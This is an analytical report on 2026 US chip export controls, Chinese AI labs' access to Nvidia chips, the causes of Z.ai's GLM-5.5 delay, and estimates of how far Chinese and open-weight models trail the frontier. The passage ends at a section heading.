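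Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that SMIC's monthly capacity grew by about 10% in the year to September. But the total includes much capacity for older, simpler chips, so it doesn't show how many more AI processors SMIC can make. In late November, Washington was also considering further restrictions on sales of chipmaking equipment and AI memory to China, according to a Bloomberg item published with AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026).

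Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Moore Threads, offer more chip designs but do not necessarily increase the total supply, because they need the same kinds of factories and memory. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese-language technology news, reports that Chinese chipmakers had a record 41% of AI accelerator shipments in 2025. The digest describes this as a share of global shipments, but it is more likely a share of shipments within China, where Hutong Research puts Nvidia's share at 55%.

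Huawei would have made most of these chips without the US rule, and other customers were already waiting for them. So for the next year or so, the rule will mainly change who gets them. Ho expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to do best because they invested early in Chinese hardware and data centers, while startups like Moonshot may have to rent from their rivals. Moonshot has one advantage because Alibaba and Tencent are also its investors.

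### Why training is harder to move

A company can serve a finished model from many separate groups of chips, so if one group fails, only its users have to wait. In pretraining, one slow or faulty chip can hold up thousands of others waiting for its results. Small calculation errors can also build up over weeks. Training software is more complex too, because it has to calculate how to adjust every parameter as well as produce an answer.

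The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips, and that the company had tried to train its R2 model on them. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for running the model. The training failure was a hardware problem in addition to the shortage of Nvidia's H20 chips, which press reports in June had linked to R2's delay.

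Huawei itself had done better. In May 2025 its researchers reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model nearly as large as GLM-5, on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% utilization. So Ascend chips could train a large model in 2025, at least for Huawei, which designed both the chips and their software.

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 and runs it on Chinese chips, according to ETO. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei claims a cluster of 1,000 Ascend chips handled V4's post-training and adjusted all of the model's parameters. If so, Chinese chips can do some of the work that Z.ai and Moonshot need most. But Huawei wants to sell the chips, and a successful run on 1,000 of them doesn't show that a lab could pretrain a model of Kimi K4's size on 10,000 or 20,000.

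Beijing's policy suggests that officials see a difference between training models and running them. In July they told companies they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200s for training, but wanted them to use Chinese processors first for running models, according to a report by The Information cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

Chinese chips can still help with training indirectly if a lab uses them to serve its users, which frees its Nvidia chips in China. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute told the Global Times that Ascend and Cambricon chips could already handle many of the tasks involved in running models.

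### Licensed imports of the H200

Chinese companies could also import Nvidia chips legally. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain exports to China. The chips must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies for this review, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second, but the Blackwell B200 does not because its TPP is about 36,000.

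The rule sets several conditions:

- The chip must already have been on sale in the United States in January 2026. Exporting it must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- Shipments of the chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test each shipment in the United States, though it can test a sample of the chips.
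- The buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote use. The seller must list any remote users from China and seven other places.

Chips made in Taiwan pass through the United States for testing on their way to China, and the US government collects a 25% tariff on them when they enter the US.

Because Z.ai is on the Entity List, the condition on remote use would probably keep it from using these chips, even through a Chinese cloud company. Moonshot is not on the list, so it could use a licensed buyer's H200s if BIS accepted it as a remote user. The rule also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites abroad, so Alibaba had a better chance of getting a license for H200s in Beijing than in Johor.

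### Why so few H200s arrived

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. But in mid-July a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China, as Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which wanted to reduce China's dependence on American technology.

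The first Nvidia H200 chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's US license seemed to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. Many ended up in Hong Kong, which can't power them, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware).

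In early November, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval. At about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, not counting cooling, they would need nearly 800 megawatts, about a sixth of Hong Kong's average electricity use. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, and The Information had reported that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total.

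On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Kress also said that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these licensed products to China in the quarter ending October 25. That is hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 chips. At the roughly $30,000 per GPU that Megaspeed paid for H200 servers, $2.4 billion would buy only about 80,000 GPUs, and few had shipped before that quarter. Either the stockpile is much smaller than Reuters' sources said, or it includes chips that Nvidia had not yet counted as sold to China.

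If the figure is right, releasing the stockpile would replace more than half of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and faster than any factory could. The American chips that Beijing is keeping out may therefore be the largest substitute for those rented abroad. Releasing far fewer chips would also help. With K3's architecture and the amount of data Moonshot used for K2, 10,000 H200s could pretrain a model of K3's size in about four weeks at 40% utilization.

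Chinese companies have also tried to buy a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export controls. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). But Nvidia might fill only 5% to 10% of the orders, as Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*. That would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards, which together would provide less computing power than 100,000 H100s, because US limits on such products keep each card below about a third of an H100's speed.

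Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* implies a later, worse estimate of about 60,000 cards at the same price. Graphics cards generally lack the fast links needed for large training runs, so they are more likely to help by taking over the work of running models for users.

### Renting in other countries

On November 12, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) cited three people who told Reuters that Chinese companies were rushing to rent Nvidia chips abroad before the rule came out. Moving rentals to countries outside the five that BIS singled out, as Moonshot hoped to do in Europe, no longer solves the problem, because large rentals to Chinese companies now need a US license anywhere in the world.

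Small rentals are still legal and affordable. The Business Times cites an index that put the rental price of a B300 at $7.19 per hour in late November. At that price, renting 300, which is close to the legal limit, would cost about $19 million a year. But to replace one million H100s this way, Chinese companies would need to rent the maximum amount at more than 1,300 separate data centers, so renting could work for a few labs but not for the whole industry.

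Larger projects are already in trouble. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center that would serve ByteDance. At least two companies that build Nvidia servers also suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia.

### Smuggled chips

*The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a Fortune commentary, values the restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. The amount of computing power this represents depends on the type of chip and on whether the total is based on Nvidia's normal prices or black-market prices.

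At the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) on mainland China's black market, AsiaOne reports. This was about three times the price a year earlier and nearly four times what Megaspeed paid. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million). The table shows what $10 billion would buy at different prices.

| Chip and price | GPUs | H100 equivalents |
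|---|---|---|
| H200 at Megaspeed's price, about $30,000 | 330,000 | 330,000 |
| GB300 at Megaspeed's price, about $52,000 | 190,000 | 480,000 |
| H200 on the black market, about $111,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Blackwell chip on the black market, about $370,000 | 27,000 | 67,000 |

Even the highest estimate for smuggled chips is less than half of the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Some of these chips have presumably been in use for years, so they are already part of China's domestic computing power, equivalent to 2.3 million H100s, and can't replace what is lost. Only newly smuggled chips would help, and Megaspeed's blacklisting and the new license requirements for Southeast Asia make those harder to get.

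Smuggling could still matter to a single lab. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had built its new model with thousands of chips dismantled abroad and brought into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and that such smuggling "seems far-fetched", according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), an account of an AFP article. In June, a Chinese report summarized by ETO described large technology companies buying restricted B300s directly instead of through intermediaries.

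Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. These traces may show which chips a lab used, but not whether the chips were smuggled into China or rented legally in Malaysia.

### Doing more with less

A company that lost 30% of its chips would have to become 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as efficient to get the same amount of work done. Moonshot estimates a 2.5-fold efficiency gain in the year between K2 and K3. At that pace, making up the loss would take a little under five months.

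That helps offset the loss, and Z.ai's looped design is another way to get more from existing work. But 30% is an average for Chinese companies, and Moonshot probably depends more on overseas chips. The calculation also leaves out the growth companies expected in overseas capacity. American labs can adopt published methods like Moonshot's while also adding chips, so greater efficiency helps Chinese labs keep improving but may not help them catch up.

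### Do the controls make China more self-sufficient?

AFP reported on November 27 that experts thought the new restrictions were reducing China's access to chips for now, while giving Beijing another reason to develop its own. Experts disagree about which effect matters more in the long run.

Shaoyu Yuan of New York University told the Associated Press that hardware controls had been effective in slowing Chinese companies, as Chan (2026) reports in *The Nvidia scandal is heightening America's AI rivalry with China*. Four years after the first broad controls, Chinese labs still prefer Nvidia's chips. "Chinese vendors are still using cutting-edge Nvidia chips to train their models," Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told AFP. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on November 18 that reduced access to computing power could make a future model take longer to develop.

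Black-market prices are stronger evidence than any of these opinions. If Ascend chips were a good substitute, few buyers would pay nearly four times the normal price for an H200, a chip based on a 2022 design. Even the Global Times quotes a Chinese telecom analyst, Xiang Ligang, who expects the gap between the best Chinese and American models to persist "for quite some time" and names advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck.

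Jensen Huang has long argued that the controls encourage Chinese competitors to Nvidia. In April he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but some evidence supports him. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from about 95% to 55% by 2025. Chinese makers of chip-production equipment increased their share of the domestic market from 10% in 2021 to 21% in 2025, according to ETO. The digest also relays a report that Beijing plans to spend 2 trillion yuan (about $300 billion) on AI computing and to require 80% of the supplies to be Chinese.

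A report covered in Hale (2026), *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, reaches a similar conclusion. Poe Zhao, founder of the publication Hello China Tech, told AFP that Nvidia's chips still make the best AI work faster and easier but "are no longer the only path".

Market shares can be misleading, though. A Chinese chipmaker's share rises when the US stops Nvidia from selling, even if the Chinese company doesn't make any more chips. The growth in equipment is more meaningful because it could eventually let China's factories produce more.

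The H200 also offers a partial test of Huang's argument. If Chinese companies build their own chips mainly because they can't buy Nvidia's, allowing sales should have weakened the effort. Instead, Beijing held back the imports and told companies to favor Chinese chips wherever they could. This suggests that lifting the controls now would do little to slow China's push for self-sufficiency, though the controls may have contributed to that push earlier by teaching Beijing not to rely on American suppliers. Tan Kong Yam, a Singaporean economist, draws a similar lesson from Huang's fall, telling Kok and colleagues that China can't depend on the goodwill of individual American executives.

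How long the controls can slow China depends less on Nvidia's sales than on whether Chinese companies can make advanced lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory in large quantities. If they can, Huawei could eventually supply far more computing power than the lost rentals provided. But new factories take years to build, and Z.ai and Moonshot need chips for models they had hoped to release within months.

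## How far the restrictions explain the delays

Only Z.ai has missed a release date, so GLM-5.5 is the only case for testing whether the restrictions delayed a model. Moonshot's twelve-month figure is still a forecast.

### What the chip rule could have caused by November

Z.ai's schedule for GLM-5.5 began to slip before BIS issued the rule on November 16. On October 21, *国产最大最强大模型GLM-5.5有望月底发布* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 快科技, relayed leaked notes from a call with an expert on Z.ai. According to the unconfirmed notes, the company would release the model in late October or early November.

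By November 22, 快科技's *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (2026) gave December as the expected release date for GLM-5.5. A day later, *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (吕, 2026) reported that Z.ai's management also expected a December release. By then, management had known the terms of the rule for a week, including the 90 days it gives data centers with existing Chinese customers. Either Z.ai did not need new overseas chips to finish the model, or it was giving investors an optimistic date.

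A data center could have turned Z.ai away before the rule required it to. Nvidia was already pressing its cloud partners to reduce their Chinese business in early November, and other Chinese companies were hurrying to rent what they could. But B300 rental prices fell by only 7% between the end of October and November 24, according to The Business Times, a drop too small to suggest that most Chinese customers had already left. No report describes Z.ai losing a rental in this period, and the canceled deal in Indonesia was Moonshot's.

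The rule therefore does little or nothing to explain the missed November date. It could still explain a further delay into 2027, which one person predicted to Reuters.

### What the distillation safeguards could have caused

The safeguards against distillation fit the timing of the delays better. Anthropic and OpenAI began tightening them at the end of August, when Z.ai was probably preparing GLM-5.5's post-training, the stage in which distilled data helps most.

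Z.ai's releases also slowed at about that time. It released GLM-5.2 on June 13 and GLM-5.3 on August 14, according to Huxiu's *GLM-5.4 之后，智谱离赚钱近了吗？* (2026) and TMTPost's *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？* (2026). GLM-5.4 followed on November 23, so the gap between releases grew from 62 days to 101. 快科技 wrote that Chinese labs had updated their models about every two months until the middle of the year, then fell out of step with American labs after September.

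Several labs slowed down at once, which suggests a shared cause, possibly the safeguards. But the article attributes the slowdown to a lack of funding and computing power and doesn't mention distillation. The slowdown was also only partial, since Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, and DeepSeek and MiniMax both released smaller models in October. Z.ai was working on a model four times the size of its last one, which would have left less time for updates even if Claude and GPT had stayed easy to distill.

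The safeguards can have caused at most one or two months of delay so far, because that is the total slip, from early November to December, and it includes delay from every other cause. This limit is a little too low, because the leaked schedule dates from October, when Z.ai may already have allowed for some trouble with distillation.

### How good the sources are

The claim that safeguards delayed GLM-5.5 rests on one anonymous person. Most of the later coverage repeats the Reuters report and adds no evidence. The Information's independent reporting supports the general claim that Chinese labs were finding Claude and GPT harder to distill, but it doesn't explain why GLM-5.5 was late.

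Someone at a lab whose model is late has an obvious reason to blame Washington, but the chip rule would have been a more comfortable excuse than the safeguards. A person who says that safeguards delayed GLM-5.5 is admitting that Z.ai relied on distilling American models. The Chinese government denies this, and the admission could help put more Chinese companies under sanctions, which makes the statement somewhat more believable. However, "familiar with the matter" could also describe an investor, a supplier or a former employee, who would have less to lose and might know less.

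On the evening of November 26, the Z.ai executive Yang Haoyi wrote on WeChat that the afternoon's reports were fake, according to 快科技's *智谱GLM-5.5延期是老外造谣* (2026), whose title calls the delay a rumor made up by foreigners. Yang gave no information about the model's progress. The article also reports that the release date was still December at an earlier investor meeting, which Morgan Stanley attended.

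The denial only partly conflicts with Reuters' account. Z.ai had not released GLM-5.5 in November, and Reuters also reported that the company hoped to release it by the end of the year. The remaining dispute is over the cause and whether the model will slip into 2027.

Yang had his own reasons to play down a delay to the flagship, because the news would have come at a bad time for Z.ai. The company's shares closed at HK$319 on November 24, down 89% from their June peak of HK$2,980, and holders of nearly 40% of the shares will be free to sell them from January 8, 2027, according to Huxiu.

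One detail in the same article makes Z.ai look more exposed to the chip rule. 快科技 reports that a cluster of 10,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs, meant for the early stages of training, was making good progress and should be fully working in 2027. That is too late to have trained a model due in December 2026, so Z.ai must have used other chips for GLM-5.5, either older Chinese ones or Nvidia's.

### Trouble with a larger model

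The leaked notes contain the most direct evidence for an ordinary technical delay. According to them, Z.ai had only recently solved problems in training, and the model has an ambitious architecture that should be fast both to train and to run. They also list GLM-5.5 at 2.5 trillion to 3.5 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion in earlier rumors. If Z.ai enlarged the model partway through planning, that alone could have delayed it by more than a month.

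A setting that works for a model with 750 billion parameters can make training unstable at 3 trillion, and the lab may find out only after weeks of computing. It then has to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model and repeat part of the run.

Chip shortages make this kind of accident take longer to fix, because a lab without spare clusters has to try fixes one after another instead of testing several at once. So even if an ordinary failure started the delay, years of US restrictions on buying chips may have lengthened it. Reuters' sources did not blame these older restrictions.

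### Computing power for paying users

Z.ai may also have needed its chips to serve customers. In October it compensated some subscribers to its coding service for a period when the model had become noticeably worse, according to 金融界's *智谱就GLM Coding Plan“降智”发补偿通知，预告新模型发布后再赠额度重置机会* (2026), a short AI-generated item. The item does not give the cause. Providers that are short of chips sometimes serve a compressed version of a model, which would make it perform worse, but a software fault would too.

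The load was certainly heavy. 东方财富网's *中国大模型周调用量连续30周第一！智谱GLM-5.4上线 3万亿参数GLM-5.5预计12月发布* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 Flash, a lighter version of GLM-5.3, processed 12.2 trillion tokens through OpenRouter in the week of November 16 to 22. If GLM-5.3 Flash had as many active parameters as GLM-5, 40 billion, the week's work, at two operations per active parameter for each token, would come to

2 × 40 billion × 12.2 trillion ≈ 9.8 × 10²³ operations,

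enough to keep about 4,000 H100s busy all week at 40% utilization. The true number could be much lower, since a "Flash" model is normally smaller and other companies may run it as well. But OpenRouter is only one of Z.ai's sales channels, and pretraining GLM-5.5 in 90 days would take somewhere between 1,700 and 17,800 H100s on the earlier assumptions. Serving customers could plausibly use as many chips as training the flagship.

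Z.ai's behavior in late November, however, doesn't suggest a severe chip shortage. When it released GLM-5.4, it gave subscribers with weekly limits 50% more usage than they had with GLM-5.3. The new model does 36% more computation per token. If the limits count tokens, a subscriber who uses the full allowance now needs about twice as much computing power as before (1.5 × 1.36 = 2.04). A company desperate for chips to finish GLM-5.5 would be unlikely to make that offer, unless it was more worried about losing customers than about delaying the model.

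### Commercial timing and Beijing

Z.ai may have held back a finished model for business reasons. According to the leaked notes, it wanted to offer GLM-5.5 on a large scale from the first day, and several cloud companies were negotiating how to share the revenue. Waiting for those contracts might explain a few weeks of the delay.

A longer deliberate delay makes little sense, because Z.ai has good reason to release GLM-5.5 as soon as it works. Its shares rose 32% on the first trading day after it released GLM-5.2 in June, and it would presumably like a similar rise before January 8. But the shares fell 6.23% the day after GLM-5.4's release, even though the company had announced a buyback of up to HK$4 billion two weeks earlier.

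Beijing's own policy is another possible cause. In mid-2026, Chinese officials held talks about limiting foreign access to the country's top models. Z.ai has been taking longer to publish its models' weights. GLM-5.2 was open source within two days of its release (Chang, *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, June 15, 2026). GLM-5.3's weights followed about two weeks after its release. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 without its weights and promised to publish them after further safety work.

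Official pressure could explain that trend, but so could real safety concerns or a wish to sell access before competitors can host the model. Official pressure is a poor explanation for GLM-5.5's delay, because a limit on foreign access would not keep Z.ai from releasing the model to Chinese customers, who didn't get it in November either. Moonshot also published the weights of K3.1 Pro that month, so there was evidently no general ban.

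### Other late models

AI companies often miss their release dates. The table's expected dates for Grok 3 and gpt-oss come from their developers. Those for the other unreleased or late models come from press reports and, for GLM-5.5, the leaked notes.

| Model | Developer | Expected | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | xAI | End of 2024 | Released February 17, 2025 | 7 weeks |
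| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta | April 2025 | Not released in 2025 | Over 8 months |
| DeepSeek R2 | DeepSeek | May 2025 | Still unreleased in August 2025 | Over 2 months |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | June 2025 | Released August 5, 2025 | At least 5 weeks |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | Mid-February 2026 | Released in April 2026 | About 2 months |
| GLM-5.3 weights | Z.ai | Model announced August 14, 2026 | Published at the end of August | About 2 weeks after the announcement |
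| GLM-5.5 | Z.ai | Early November 2026 | Expected in December | At least 1 month |

The American delays matter most because no export control limited those companies' chips and none of them depended on distilling a foreign competitor's models. xAI and OpenAI were still more than a month late, and Meta's largest model was delayed far longer. A slip from November to December is well within that range and needs no special explanation.

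The Chinese delays are less useful as a baseline. R2 was late partly because of chip shortages and DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei's Ascend chips, so the restrictions contributed to that delay too. The table also includes only models that were late, so it can't show how often labs keep to their schedules. Z.ai's recent record was good. In August, Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) quoted Bloomberg as saying the company was "iterating fast".

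The safeguards probably delayed Z.ai by some weeks. The timing fits, and the only source who blamed them had reason to keep quiet about distillation. The safeguards are less likely to have been the main cause, because that source called them part of the explanation, and training problems with a model four times the usual size would have been enough to cause a delay this long.

### What would tell the explanations apart

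The next few months should produce better evidence than the November reports.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The chip rule | Labs that rent abroad fall behind after mid-February, while labs with enough chips in China keep to their schedules |
| Distillation safeguards | Chinese labs slow down again if Google adopts similar defenses |
| Problems with a larger model | Z.ai describes failed or repeated training runs, or releases a model well below 3 trillion parameters |
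| Demand from paying users | Z.ai limits new subscriptions or cuts usage allowances, and GLM-5.5 follows soon afterward |
| Commercial timing | The release coincides with large cloud contracts or comes just before January 8 |
| Beijing's policy | Chinese customers get GLM-5.5 on time, but foreign customers don't |

A release in December would show that the forecast about the chip rule was too pessimistic. It would be much weaker evidence about the safeguards, because the missed month would still need an explanation. The date Z.ai finished pretraining would be the most useful evidence for explaining it. The safeguards would be a much more likely cause if pretraining was done by September and post-training then took unusually long, but a very unlikely one if pretraining ran into November.

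## How far Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier

Delays matter more if they leave Chinese models further behind the best American ones. Estimates of that lag in 2026 ranged from a couple of weeks to eight months, and much of the disagreement comes from different methods of converting test scores into time.

### Turning scores into months

One method is to look up when the frontier first reached the trailing model's score:

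lag = today − date when the frontier first reached that score

Another is to divide the gap in points by the frontier's usual rate of improvement:

lag = (frontier score − trailing score) ÷ frontier's gain per year

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, publishes scores that suit both methods. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on November 9, 2026. The previous high was GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

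In Epoch's data from September 1, Kimi K3 scores 157.3 points and GLM-5.2 scores 152.0. The table shows the resulting lags in months.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First frontier model with a higher score | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 5, 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 18, 2025 |
| Lag at release, by date | 4 | 7 |
| Lag at release, by points | 4 | 9 |
| Lag on November 9, by date | 8 | 12 |
| Lag on November 9, by points | 14 | 19 |

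The methods gave similar estimates of K3's lag when it came out in July, but by November the estimates were six months apart because the frontier had sped up. It gained 11.5 points from June 9 to November 9, or about 27 points a year, roughly twice the usual 14. Dividing by 14 therefore counts those five months of progress as ten. Dividing K3's gap by 27 instead gives a lag of seven months, close to the result by date.

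The date method has its own weakness, because it depends on when frontier labs happen to release models. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.7 in January 2025. OpenAI's o1 had passed that level five weeks earlier, so R1 lagged by about one month. But the newest frontier model that R1 beat was four months old. For K3, the same two ways of counting give four and five months. K3's score is also uncertain, with a 90% range from 154.7 to 159.7. Even if the frontier scores were exact, K3's lag at release could be anywhere from three to seven months.

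The November rows cover two older models, so they don't show China's position that month. Epoch's September data don't include GLM-5.3, GLM-5.4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, but earlier updates suggest how much these models might improve. GLM-5.1 scored 4.7 points more than GLM-5, and Kimi K2.6 scored 2.8 points more than K2.5. If K3.1 Pro gained three to five points over K3, it would score 160 to 162, a level the frontier reached between late April and early June. In November, that would put it five to seven months behind by date, and ten to twelve by points.

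### Chinese models and open-weight models

Chinese and open-weight models overlap, but Alibaba sells some of its models only through an API, and American companies also publish weights. Many articles treat the two groups as one because the best open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese. From March 31 to April 7, 2026, Alibaba's API-only Qwen 3.6 Plus had the highest ECI score of any Chinese model, about one point above the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.5.

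A Chinese model can be available for a while before its weights are published. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on October 23 and planned to publish the weights on November 4, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 through December 2025, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. It also found that open-weight models from any country trailed the frontier by an average of four months between January and late May 2026.

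The figures for open-weight and Chinese models cover different periods, so they don't show that open-weight models are three months closer to the frontier. Epoch's earlier figure for open-weight models, a three-month lag from January 2023 to October 2025, is a better comparison for the Chinese average. Meta's open-weight Llama models account for part of the difference, because they were ahead of China's best models for some of that period. In July 2024, Llama 3.1-405B scored more than three points above the leading Chinese model.

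The four-month figure also relies on a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older frontier model in at least 5% of those recalculations. If the open-weight model needed a higher score outright, the average lag would be six months. The average gap was eight points, or about seven months at 14 points a year.

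### The estimates side by side

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). Epoch's scores support this estimate, since GPT-5 had passed V4 Pro's level more than eight months before V4 Pro came out. But V4 Pro was not the best Chinese or open-weight model at the time. Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, was only five months behind on Epoch's index. CAISI's figure is therefore a good estimate for DeepSeek's model but too high for China as a whole.

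The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. The blogger thezvi judged in *On Kimi K3* that K3 was at least four months behind and most likely six.

In July, only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked above K3 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently. Fable 5 had come out five weeks before K3, so K3's lag on this index was five weeks.

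The newest estimate, from EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), is that K3.1 Pro reached the level of a proprietary American model within 93 days, as measured by the Progress Index v1. The lag behind the frontier could be longer, because a new American model may only match an older one. Claude Opus 5, for example, came out on July 24 with an ECI score that GPT-5.5 Pro had reached in April.

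| Source | Date or period | Trailing models | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese | ECI | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight | ECI, by date | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's own evaluation | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, via The Decoder | By mid-2026 | Open-weight | Earlier UK AISI analysis | 4 to 7 months |
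| thezvi | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Judgment | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Calculated from Artificial Analysis | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Ranking, by date | 5 weeks |
| DeepSeek researchers, via Cornelißen | October 2026 | Chinese | Internal guess | 3 to 6 months |
| Calculated from Epoch AI | November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Assumed ECI score, by date | 5 to 7 months |
| EconoTimes | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index v1 | 93 days behind one US model |

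Most of these estimates put the gap at roughly four to eight months. The most careful ones, from Epoch and CAISI, use data from before the distillation safeguards and the new chip rule, so they can't show whether either has widened the gap.

The headline of *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the possible lag as "up to nine months", but DeepSeek's researchers expected a lag that long only if distillation ended completely.

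Other widely quoted figures give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. Bloomberg's June figure is more than twice Stanford's earlier one, even though Bloomberg's analysts thought the gap was shrinking, so the two must measure different things.

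Percentages can also make a lag look smaller than it is. When K3 came out, its ECI score was about 3% below Fable 5's, but frontier models had taken about four months to improve by that much.

### Signs that the gap is small

K3's release changed many people's minds about how far China trails. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American officials and AI leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded to K3 with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the gap at a couple of weeks. That estimate is hard to defend even on the Artificial Analysis index, where K3 was five weeks behind.

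K3's best-known result is its first place in Arena's test of front-end coding, the work of building the visible parts of websites. Users compare two models' results and vote for the better one. K3 scored 1,679 and Fable 5 scored 1,631, according to The Decoder. That 48-point lead in Elo rating means users would prefer K3's work to Fable 5's about 57% of the time. This is a real advantage, but front-end coding is a narrow kind of work in which appearance counts for a lot.

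K3 also did well on a test its developers could not have studied. In AA-Briefcase, AI agents produce spreadsheets, presentations and other documents from thousands of private input files. Artificial Analysis gave K3 an Elo rating of 1,543, just behind Fable 5's 1,574 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's 1,501. Kimi K2.6, three months older, scored 816. K3 spent nearly an hour on the average task, so the result is also evidence against the idea that Chinese models do well only on short tasks.

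A month earlier, GLM-5.2 had come second to Fable 5 in Arena's web development ranking. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, it also beat Fable 5 by 34.3% to 30.7% on PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which an agent fine-tunes four language models.

K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index in October with 55 points, two more than GPT-6 Astra (송, 2026, *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴*). GPT-6 Astra held the ECI record at the time, so the two indexes rank the top models differently.

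K3 had scored 57 in July. K3.1 Pro is meant to be the better model, so Artificial Analysis presumably changed its scale after that, and scores from the two dates can't be compared. By early December, K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes.

### Why benchmarks can flatter the followers

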